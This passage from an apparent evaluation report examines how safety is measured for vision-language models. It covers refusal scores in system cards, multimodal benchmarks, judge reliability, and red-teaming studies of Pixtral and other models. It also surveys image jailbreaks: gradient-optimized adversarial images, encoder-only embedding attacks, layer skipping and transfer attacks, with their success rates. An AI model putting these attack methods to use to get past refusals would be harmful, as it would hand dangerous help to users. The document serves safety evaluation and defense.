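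By 2026, OpenAI was scoring image input separately. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Testers sent forbidden requests that combined text and an image, and measured the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
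| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.9 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.6 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

These percentages are more useful than anything in the open documents of 2023 and 2024 because readers can use them to compare models and see where one got worse. On extremism, Luna's rate of unsafe replies was 3.4 percent, more than double GPT-5.5's 1.4 percent. OpenAI writes that minor regressions in the table are not statistically significant, but does not say there how many prompts it used.

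The number can be roughly bounded. Suppose each model answered n independent prompts. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is then

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

n must be below about 450 for a difference of 2 percentage points not to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. So if OpenAI's statement covers Luna's score on extremism, the test probably had a few hundred prompts at most. "Not significant" would then mean only that the test was too small to show whether Luna was worse.

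The image tests are also narrower than the text tests. The same card reports scores for typed requests in eight categories, including violent and nonviolent crime, gore, and sexual content involving minors. None of these appears in the image table, which also omits the identification of people, a central topic of the GPT-4V card. The two documents therefore don't show whether GPT-5.6 refuses to identify a stranger in an image as reliably as GPT-4V did three years earlier.

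Another weakness is that the image test is too easy. OpenAI kept it even though every score is above 96 percent, but replaced its older text tests because models were scoring too close to the maximum. It built the new text tests from real conversations that its models had handled badly. On these, Luna scored 58.5 percent for gore, down from 80.0 percent for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported the decline. A harder image test might separate the models more clearly.

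OpenAI also tried to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply again and classified the results automatically. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The company left out conversations that included images or other media, so the forecast does not cover the risks discussed here.

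OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, again reports separate image scores from the same kind of test. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that a decline on hate was not statistically significant. Two shorter OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also include a section on vision. Separate image scores are now routine at OpenAI, though the test behind them is limited.

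The Astra card also has a dated change log. In September, for instance, OpenAI corrected results on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. An open-weight developer could keep such a log just as easily, and it would help people who chose to download the model based on the original figures.

### Scores that depend on the service

The developer of a closed model can reasonably include its filters in its safety tests, because every user's request goes through them. For an open-weight model, the fairer comparison is with tests of the closed model alone, and the newer cards contain more of those. In both the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI tested the model on challenging text prompts without the surrounding safeguards. It does not say whether it did the same for the tests in the vision sections.

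An outside test from the autumn of 2026 shows that external filters can hide how rarely a model refuses on its own. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology and does not examine images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received several versions of an unreleased OpenAI model that had different safeguards but, at first, the same weights. The model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening when all safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused with the external filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

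If SecureBio had tested only the complete service, it would have found nothing wrong. That result would have been largely correct for users of the hosted model, but useless if OpenAI had been about to publish the weights.

Refusals can also depend on a system prompt, text that the provider places before every conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in parts of child safety. The company dealt with most of these problems by changing the system prompt on its website, and planned to address them when training later models. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the website's system prompt helped.

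Changing the system prompt is a sensible repair for a hosted product because it is quick and reaches every user of the website. An open-weight developer can publish a recommended system prompt, but anyone who downloads the model can delete the prompt, so the developer would have had to fix the problem in training before release.

Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The same weights can therefore have two quite different safety results, so a card has to state which product each score describes. A developer that releases open weights cannot reserve the less restricted version for people it has vetted.

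Closed developers also change refusals late in the process. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's disclosure that, after the two models became less resistant to jailbreaks, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Readers can learn from such a disclosure that an update can weaken safety, which is easy to miss if a developer reports only the final score.

### What outsiders can check

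Outsiders can more easily fill in what a developer leaves out when the weights are public, an advantage that the table of documents doesn't show. Meta published no refusal rates for Llama 3.2 Vision, but anyone with suitable hardware can measure them, with or without a filter, and another team can repeat the test on identical files years later. Mistral AI retested Llama on charts in this way.

Checking a closed model's published results depends largely on the developer's cooperation. To check the 98 percent refusal rate for identification, a researcher would need GPT-4V and its surrounding service as they were in September 2023, and OpenAI controls both. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from more recent versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. It also changes its policies, test sets and grading over time, and advises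 against comparing scores across cards.

Closed developers can partly make up for this by giving outsiders special access, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026, delivered its first findings four days later and had an updated version by 6 November. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. But the developer chooses who gets access, which versions they receive and for how long, and other researchers cannot repeat the work.

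Most outsiders can inspect open weights only after publication, when a correction no longer reaches every copy. An open-weight developer that wants a test like SecureBio's has to arrange it before release, by giving a few independent teams the files it intends to publish early enough to act on their findings.

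## Testing the model as released with text and images

An independent team that gets a model's files before release would probably begin by testing the model as it will be released. Tests with harmful prompts usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer.

The rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o answered unsafely on 1 percent of the prompts in one public test set and 79 percent in another.

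### Where to put the harm

A team testing whether a model will help someone steal a bicycle can divide the request between image and text in several ways.

| Type of prompt | Image | Typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in the image | A page with a written request for help stealing a bicycle | A neutral question about the page |
| Harmless image, harmful text | An ordinary street | The request for help |
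| Harm only in combination | A stranger's bicycle, locked to a railing | A question about how to take "this" home unnoticed |
| Text-only twin | None | The whole request in words |
| Harmless look-alike | The same locked bicycle | A question about which lock is hardest to cut |

Writing a harmful request inside an image tests whether the model still refuses when it has to read the request there. Pairing a typed harmful request with a harmless street scene tests only whether adding a picture disturbs a refusal, because the typed words already reveal the purpose. When the harm comes from the combination of text and image, the model has to understand both and connect them. Comparing each test with a text-only version of the same request shows whether a refusal carries over from text to images.

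Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) built *MSTS*, a test set in which every prompt is harmful only when its image and text are combined. One example is a photograph of bleach with a question about whether to drink it. They paired 200 photographs with short phrases and worded each phrase as both a question and a statement of intent, which gave 400 prompts in 40 hazard categories. They wrote the prompts by hand in simple English, with an unsophisticated user in mind, and used no elaborate tricks. They also wrote a text-only version of every prompt.

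MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open-weight model from China, gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent of the prompts with images and 2.5 percent of their text-only versions. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0 percent for both. MiniCPM's refusals therefore carried over only partly to images.

Language made a larger difference. On the half of the prompts worded as questions, MiniCPM gave unsafe answers 3.0 percent of the time in English and 36.5 percent of the time in Hindi. GPT-4o gave none in any of the eleven languages.

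### Test sets that give the answer away

Many older test sets include images but barely test how models handle them. Röttger and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a text request that is already unsafe, with a picture added for emphasis. Testers can easily produce such prompts by illustrating harmful requests from text-only tests, but a model can refuse them based on the text alone.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, measured this leak. Let J be a judge that labels a prompt safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. An unsafe prompt leaks if

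J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe,

so that the judge reaches the same verdict without the image. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's safety filter, as the judge for four existing test sets. In one of them, SafeBench, the filter flagged 54.8 percent of the complete prompts, and 54.4 percent were unsafe both with the image and as text alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four sets.

A filter that makes little use of images would produce the same small gap, so this check is not conclusive. Better evidence comes from a training experiment in which Hu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open-weight model, extra safety training that contained no images. Its share of safe answers rose from 50.6 to 96.4 percent on SafeBench, but only from 6.6 to 14.0 percent on VLSBench, their own set of 2,241 prompts designed to avoid the leak. The model had mostly learned to react to harmful words,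 which the SafeBench results alone could not show.

The result was less clear-cut for Qwen2-VL 7B. Text-only training raised its share of safe answers on VLSBench from 13.8 to 67.4 percent, while training with images raised it to 78.4 percent. Safety training on text alone can therefore make answers to prompts with images safer, at least in a stronger model. However, if a model has been trained to refuse only on text, a test whose written prompts reveal the harmful content of the images is still likely to overstate its safety.

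To remove the leak, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions so that they no longer described the image. The images came from existing collections and an image generator. GPT-4o then removed question-image pairs that did not match or were harmless, and the researchers did a final manual review. This method produces far more prompts than writing them by hand, but the final set partly reflects what GPT-4o classifies as dangerous.

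### What counts as a harmful answer

The results for two models on MSTS and VLSBench show how much depends on the test set.

| Model | Unsafe answers on MSTS (percent) | Unsafe answers on VLSBench (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.3 | 86.2 |

The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored 73.7 percent on VLSBench, better than GPT-4o. MSTS has no result for the model because Meta released it after the tests.

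Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. In MSTS, Röttger and colleagues count an answer as unsafe only if it explicitly supports the dangerous action, while Hu and colleagues treat any direct response without a refusal or warning as unsafe. A reply that describes the bottle of bleach and ignores the question would be safe under the MSTS rule and probably unsafe under Hu and colleagues' rule.

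Röttger and colleagues call a reply "safe by accident" when the model misunderstands the picture, asks for context it already has or says something irrelevant. Such replies made up 53.0 percent of Qwen2-VL 7B's answers and 5.5 percent of GPT-4o's. A weak model can therefore have a low attack success rate because it fails to understand the prompts, and its successor could be more dangerous simply because it reads images better. Reporting these answers separately would help users avoid mistaking a failure to understand for safe behavior.

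Even if every accidental answer by GPT-4o counted as unsafe, its MSTS rate would be only 6.5 percent, so most of the gap must come from the prompts and judges rather than the scoring rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer rely on comparing unlike rates, or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to. A ranking is more trustworthy when one team has given every model the same prompts and scored the answers by the same rule.

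The choice of judge can change a score just as much. For MSTS, 18 researchers labeled 4,000 answers from ten models, with two researchers reading each answer. The two agreed on whether the answer was safe 97.4 percent of the time, and experts settled the disagreements. By the published rates, about 182 answers (4.6 percent) were unsafe.

Röttger and colleagues then checked how well AI models could reproduce these labels. GPT-4o flagged 91 percent of the unsafe answers, but only 19 percent of its flags were correct. It must have flagged about 870 answers, or about 22 percent of the total. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged only 20 percent of the unsafe answers, and 55 percent of its flags were correct, which implies an overall unsafe rate below 2 percent. The reported unsafe rate for the same 4,000 answers could therefore have been 2, 5 or 22 percent, depending on which labels were used.

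AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, and newer AI judges may be better. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) used GPT-5.4 as its judge and compared the verdicts with human labels for 200 results. The verdicts and labels agreed on the main decision 92.5 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 had also helped write the reference answers, so the test and the judge could share mistakes. A developer that uses an AI judge should have people label a random sample and publish both error rates.

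Testers also have to decide how many times to try each prompt. Röttger and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, but a model's answers can vary, and someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like. If a prompt has a 10 percent chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

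### Harmless look-alikes

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. To catch this, testers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about bicycle locks.

Li and Liu built these comparisons into their test set of 1,181 original prompts and 2,452 altered versions. An alteration might remove a dangerous object from the image or change the user's purpose from causing harm to preventing it. The model should become more willing to help when the danger is removed and give the same answer when only an irrelevant detail changes.

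Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.7 percent of unsafe prompts, the smallest share among the eleven models. The judge also classified 29.6 percent of its results as over-refusals. In pairs that matched an unsafe original with a safe version, the model recognized 77.9 percent of the originals as unsafe, but it stopped warning or refusing on the safe version in only 74.9 percent of those cases.

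Safety instructions can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) added such instructions to Qwen3-VL 8B's system prompt. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests to mark something in an image rose from 9.7 to 39.5 percent. Its refusal rate for a control set of harmless questions that called for answers in words rose from zero to 43.7 percent. A test of only the harmful requests would have made the instructions look successful.

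### Current scores for open models

*EviSafe* includes several fairly recent open-weight models. Another test set, from *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures taken before, during or after an activity. The question never gives the harmful purpose, so the model has to infer it from the scene. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, as each paper defines success.

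| Model | Weights | Li and Liu | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Open | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Open | 38.7 | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 42.7 | 67.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | Open | 62.9 | Not tested |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | Open | Not tested | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 20.7 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 54.0 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | Not tested | 45.6 |
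| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | Not tested | 54.1 |

All of these models often gave harmful help when the danger was partly or wholly in the image. In the 2024 MSTS tests, every open model had a higher unsafe rate than every commercial model, but in the newer tests the open models were not consistently worse than the closed ones. The newer tests are harder and cover different models, so they do not prove that the gap has closed. Neither paper tested Kimi K3, and most of the open models they tested are small.

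In OpenAI's own image test, GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsafe replies at most 3.4 percent of the time in any category. On the scenes chosen by Wu and colleagues, it did so 54.1 percent of the time, even though they counted blocked requests as failed attacks.

The scene scores warrant caution. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and an answer could count as a success with a harmfulness score of only 3 out of 10 if it was detailed enough and served the harmful purpose. The 375 prompts also cover only 75 scenes, each shown in five visual styles. If each scene counts as one observation, Qwen3-VL 8B's rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Its lead over Luna is therefore unreliable, but its lead over Gemma is probably real.

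A refusal rate can also depend on the kind of answer a tester requests. Shayegani and colleagues put the same 659 harmful questions to Qwen3-VL 8B in two forms. The model refused 78.0 percent when it had to answer in words and 9.7 percent when it had to mark the relevant part of the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell less, from 93.6 to 74.1 percent. An agent or robot might act directly on a marked location, so a developer that advertises the ability to mark images should test refusals for it separately.

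### Appen's two studies

None of these test sets has published results for Pixtral. Two studies by Appen, which supplies human-labeled data to AI developers, do cover it, and people rated every answer.

The earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), used 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior, written by 26 experienced red teamers. Half of the prompts included images, and the other half were text-only versions of the same prompts. Seventeen people rated four models' answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them. The attack success rates were about 62 percent for Pixtral 12B, 39 percent for Qwen VL Plus, 19 percent for GPT-4o and 11 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

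*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) repeated the test with 12 raters and a newer model from each developer. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings of eight models. The paper also restates the first round's results, but the rates in its main text differ from those in its appendix.

| Model | 2025 study: image / text | 2026 main text: image / text | 2026 appendix: image / text |
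|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 61 / 64 | 72 / 63 | 61 / 63 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45 / 32 | 36 / 32 | 47 / 31 |
| GPT-4o | 8 / 30 | 6.7 / 4.3 | 9 / 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 / 14 | Both below 3 | 5 / 12 |

The main text is also inconsistent about which kind of prompt worked better. Ford and colleagues write that text-only prompts caused more harm across all the first-round models, but the rates they give just before are higher with images for Pixtral, Qwen and GPT-4o. In the appendix, text-only prompts worked much better against GPT-4o and somewhat better against Claude, prompts with images worked better against Qwen VL Plus, and there was almost no difference for Pixtral.

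The odd figures probably come from a regression in the 2025 study, which Van Doren and Ford used to estimate each model's chance of giving a harmful answer. The estimates were 71.5 percent for Pixtral, 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and 2.8 percent for Claude. These match the image figures in the later paper's main text, although the regression covered both text and image prompts. A regression estimate like this describes a typical prompt, whereas an attack success rate is the raw share of harmful answers across easy and hard prompts, so the two can differ widely for the same data.

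The appendix is the better source because it closely matches the 2025 study and its counts of ratings reproduce most of the overall rates. For example, 7,392 of Pixtral 12B's 11,852 ratings, or 62.4 percent, were 2 or higher. The counts also show that the reported rate is the share of ratings that were "mildly harmful" or worse. The scale defines "mildly harmful" as having a minor, negligible impact. The next table gives the rates when only ratings of 3 or higher count.

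| Model | Rated 2 or higher (percent) | Rated 3 or higher (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9 | 26.9 |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT models became more vulnerable between generations, but under the stricter rule, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, the distinction that determines whether it counts as a success in the published rates. The raters also changed between rounds, which may explain some of the apparent change in the models.

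A change in refusal style could explain the rise in mild ratings. Stock refusals with no further content accounted for 62.8 percent of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 usually engaged with the prompt harmlessly instead. Raters have almost nothing to object to in a stock refusal, but they may find a sentence in a longer reply mildly harmful.

The finding about Pixtral is much firmer. Both Pixtral models were worse than all the others under either rule, and more than half of Pixtral 12B's ratings were at least "moderately harmful". The number of ratings makes the results look more precise than they are, because many people rated each answer and each prompt had a twin. If each of the 363 pairs counts as one observation, Pixtral 12B's 62 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, which still leaves it far above Qwen VL Plus's 39 percent.

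Both studies accessed every model through its developer's service, so neither directly tested downloaded files. The researchers could not see whether a service added filters or instructions, so Pixtral's weights alone might perform worse than its score suggests. Qwen VL Plus is a hosted product, and its 39 percent result should not be used for the downloadable Qwen-VL or Qwen2-VL. Another team could find out how the published weights perform by running the 726 prompts on them.

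The Appen results also seem to conflict with MSTS, where images made MiniCPM less safe. Prompt design explains much of the difference. Of Appen's 363 prompts with images, 211 paired a harmless picture with harmful typed text, 89 had harmful text in the image, and only 63 combined a harmful image with harmless text. Most of the test therefore measured whether adding a picture to an already harmful request helped the attacker, and often it did not. MSTS measured whether the model noticed harm that was not apparent from the text alone.

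### Enkrypt AI's test of Pixtral

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, a US company that sells security products for AI systems, published its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* on Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large. The company wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then turned them into pairs of images and text. People helped review the models' answers, which were text only. On average, 68 percent of the prompts produced harmful content.

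The company also calculated that Pixtral was 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child exploitation content. For CBRN content, the ratio is 40 in the summary, "18 to 40" in the introduction and 18 for Pixtral Large in the detailed results. Enkrypt AI does not explain the range. Its summary also names Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, as a comparison. Its results section describes the CBRN test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, without radiological or nuclear questions.

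These inconsistencies make the ratios hard to interpret, and the description of the method is not detailed enough to resolve them. It does not give the number of reviewers or how often they agreed. For the child exploitation prompts, reviewers looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage", which could cover anything from detailed help to an awkward reply. The description also does not mention text-only versions of the prompts or harmless prompts that resemble them. Nobody should publish a working set of child exploitation prompts, but agreement rates and counts for each model would not help an attacker.

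Enkrypt AI also tested the models through hosted services, Pixtral Large on Amazon's cloud platform and Pixtral 12B on Mistral's own, so the results describe those services at the time of testing.

The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It recommends safety training, continuous red-teaming, filters and monitoring, and it sells a platform that detects, removes and monitors AI risks. But Appen's raters, using different prompts, also found the Pixtral models the most vulnerable of those they tested, and Mistral states in the model card for Pixtral 12B that the model has no moderation mechanisms. Pixtral probably did answer harmful prompts often, but the exact rates are much less certain.

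Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, quotes a Mistral spokesperson as saying that the company had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. The spokesperson also said that Mistral was partnering with Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, on red-teaming for this risk. Thorn told Davies that it was in discussions with Mistral but was not then working with it on any red-teaming. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson does not dispute Enkrypt AI's figures or give any test results from Mistral.

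### Why a ratio can mislead

The ratio of 60 made headlines, but a ratio is unstable when the comparison model almost never fails. In an invented test, one model gives harmful answers to 300 of 500 prompts, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 64 percent. A second model gives harmful answers to only 5 of the same prompts, so the ratio is 300/5 = 60.

Now suppose that the second model had failed on 3 or 8 prompts instead. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a ratio R, with a successes against one model and b against the other in n prompts each, is

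R × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)).

This treats the two sets of results as independent. It gives the following intervals.

| Failures by the second model | Its rate (95 percent interval) | Ratio (95 percent interval) | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 500 | 0.6 percent (0.2 to 1.8) | 100 (32 to 310) | 59.4 points |
| 5 of 500 | 1.0 percent (0.4 to 2.3) | 60 (25 to 144) | 59.0 points |
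| 8 of 500 | 1.6 percent (0.8 to 3.1) | 37.5 (19 to 75) | 58.4 points |

Five answers out of 500 can lower the ratio from 100 to 37.5, while the difference between the rates changes by one percentage point. A judge who was slightly stricter with the second model could have the same effect.

Enkrypt AI's child exploitation ratio of 60 must rest on very few failures by the comparison models. The test had 500 prompts, so those models failed on at most 8 of them, assuming they received the same set. The ratio also doesn't show how often the worse model fails, since 60 failures against one would give the same figure. The model's own failure rate, with its confidence interval, is more useful to a company deciding whether to publish the weights.

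## Testing against people who hold the image encoder and the weights

People can write test prompts by hand without looking inside the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can instead use them to calculate an image that makes a harmful answer more likely. The image may look like noise or an ordinary photograph, and it can get past refusals that hold up well against handwritten prompts.

### Why images are easier to attack than text

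A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token slightly, so they must search for a harmful combination by trial and error. An image is a grid of numbers, each of which can be changed slightly. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the probability of a chosen answer.

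Let J(x) be a score that rises with that probability for an image x, and let gᵢ be the gradient for pixel value i. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If an attacker can change each image value by at most ε, the largest possible gain is about ε Σ|gᵢ|. A 512 by 512 pixel color image has 786,432 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect on the model's answer.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried both text and image attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Against Vicuna, a text model tuned to avoid toxic replies, the better of two text attacks succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. Calculated images succeeded every time against four early vision-language models, three of them built on Vicuna. The standard for success was low, since a reply only had to contain a chosen toxic phrase.

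### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, define all three for images. In a version that also covers jailbreaks, a model f receives an image x and a text q, and the attacker looks for a changed image x′ such that

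S(f(x′, q), q) = 1 and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The scoring rule S equals 1 when the attack succeeds. Success might mean that the model gives a wrong description of a photograph, a sentence the attacker chose, or an answer it would normally refuse to give. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the top of the color scale, so 8/255 lets each color value move by up to eight steps.

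A small limit (ε) on changes to the image is realistic for only some attackers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants an image for an honest person's assistant to read. The third party's image may have to look ordinary, so the limit makes sense in that case. A malicious user with a private copy of the model does not care what the image looks like. Good results under a small ε are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against people who download it to get harmful help.

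*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks against language models, divides attackers by access into white-box and black-box. Black-box attackers see only the model's responses but may practice on other models. Vision-language models add a level in between, because an attacker may have only the image encoder.

### Access to the whole model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on 30 open-weight models, using images optimized against one model at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for, and a single image worked for many harmful requests. Models whose language component had safety training took about as long to break as those without it. Most of these were research models, and building a vision-language model can accidentally remove some of the language model's safety training.

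In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL 7B on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful text requests. The model complied with 0.4 percent of the requests without an attack, and with 72.7 percent when the attack added one calculated image and altered the wording. A tester who used only the original requests would have concluded that the model refuses almost all of them.

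Someone with the whole model can also change how its parts connect without altering the image or the weights. The connector normally receives vectors from a layer near the end of the encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) took vectors from other layers while pairing harmful typed requests with harmless pictures. In one test, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 83.3 percent of the time with vectors from early layers and 51.2 percent with vectors from late ones. Llama 3.2 Vision also became more likely to give harmful answers when the researchers skipped encoder layers.

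Some of these answers were of little use to an attacker. The automatic judge counted a reply as unsafe if it agreed to a request, even without giving instructions. With early layers, LLaVA-1.5 also answered only 24.8 percent of ordinary questions about images correctly, compared with 74.1 percent for late layers. That loss hardly matters to an attacker whose request is entirely in the text. A more important risk is that companies, which sometimes skip layers to make a model faster, could weaken its refusals without noticing.

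A test of calculated images needs a baseline, because any image can have some effect. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, report that adding a blank image to harmful text requests raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B by 28 percent on one test set. They also found that many harmful replies contained safety warnings, and that the model's internal vectors for harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones even when the model complied. They conclude that the model still recognizes the harm but the image keeps it from refusing. Their main evidence comes from requests whose text is openly harmful, so it may not apply when the harm is only in the picture.

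### Access to the encoder alone

Because the language model receives only the encoder's vectors, an attacker who has the encoder can look for a harmless-looking image whose vectors resemble those of a harmful one. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes such attacks on several models, made with access only to the vision encoder. Fox and colleagues give its success rate on LLaVA as 91 percent for the best of several variants.

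The encoder is often the easiest part to obtain. LLaVA and Qwen-VL both build on public encoders, and LLaVA's is OpenAI's CLIP. Reusing an encoder can also expose several models to the same attack. An assessor could compute one set of adversarial images and try it on every model in a family that shares an encoder, such as Ministral 3.

### Access to outputs alone, and the dispute over transfer

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can compute an altered image on a different, open-weight model and hope that it also works on the target. Fox and colleagues summarize a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues in which altered images misled Google's Bard 22 percent of the time, GPT-4V 45 percent and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86 percent. Those attacks targeted image recognition, so the rates do not measure how often an image would get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

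Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images had almost no transfer between models. Images made for one model failed on the others, and so did images made to work on eight models at once. Sharing an encoder or a language model made no difference. Transfer appeared only between near-copies. When two models started from identical parts and had overlapping training data, attacking one raised the other's score for harmful help from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once usually produced strong transfer to it. The researchers do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

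*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Two models can behave identically while storing information in different internal forms. Suppose one model's internal vectors are a random rotation of the other's. A change to the first model's vectors will then have, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the second, where H is the number of entries in each vector. For Pixtral, H is 5,120, so the fraction is about 1.1 percent, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

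Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments are consistent with this idea. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the vision-language models they compared had similar image vectors after the connector. When they skipped the connector and attacked the language model's image vectors directly, the attacks did transfer.

Cui and colleagues then reported much better transfer with images calculated on Qwen2-VL 7B alone. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that succeeded.

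| Model | Original request | Altered wording, no image | Altered wording and calculated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (used to make the image) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The altered wording accounted for nearly all of the increase for LLaVA-1.6, while the image accounted for most of it for the other models. However, the table has no column for altered wording with a blank image, and given Wei and colleagues' result, part of the increase might come from the presence of any picture.

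Differences between the designs could explain the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues let the search use any pixel values and aimed for exact replies. They suspected that this much freedom led the search to patterns specific to the attacked model. Cui and colleagues restricted the images, accepted replies with a similar meaning and also changed the text. When they removed the restrictions on the image, the average success rate on the four other models in the table fell from 57.6 to 29.9 percent. The restricted images contained shapes like letters, which may carry over because most of these models learn to read text.

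The studies also used different models and scoring rules, so their rates are not directly comparable. The studies suggest that images exploiting one model's quirks rarely work on other models, but images using features that many models have learned sometimes do.

### What transfer means for closed models

Cui and colleagues also tried their image on three small closed models, using a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones.

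| Model | Without attack (percent) | With attack (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |

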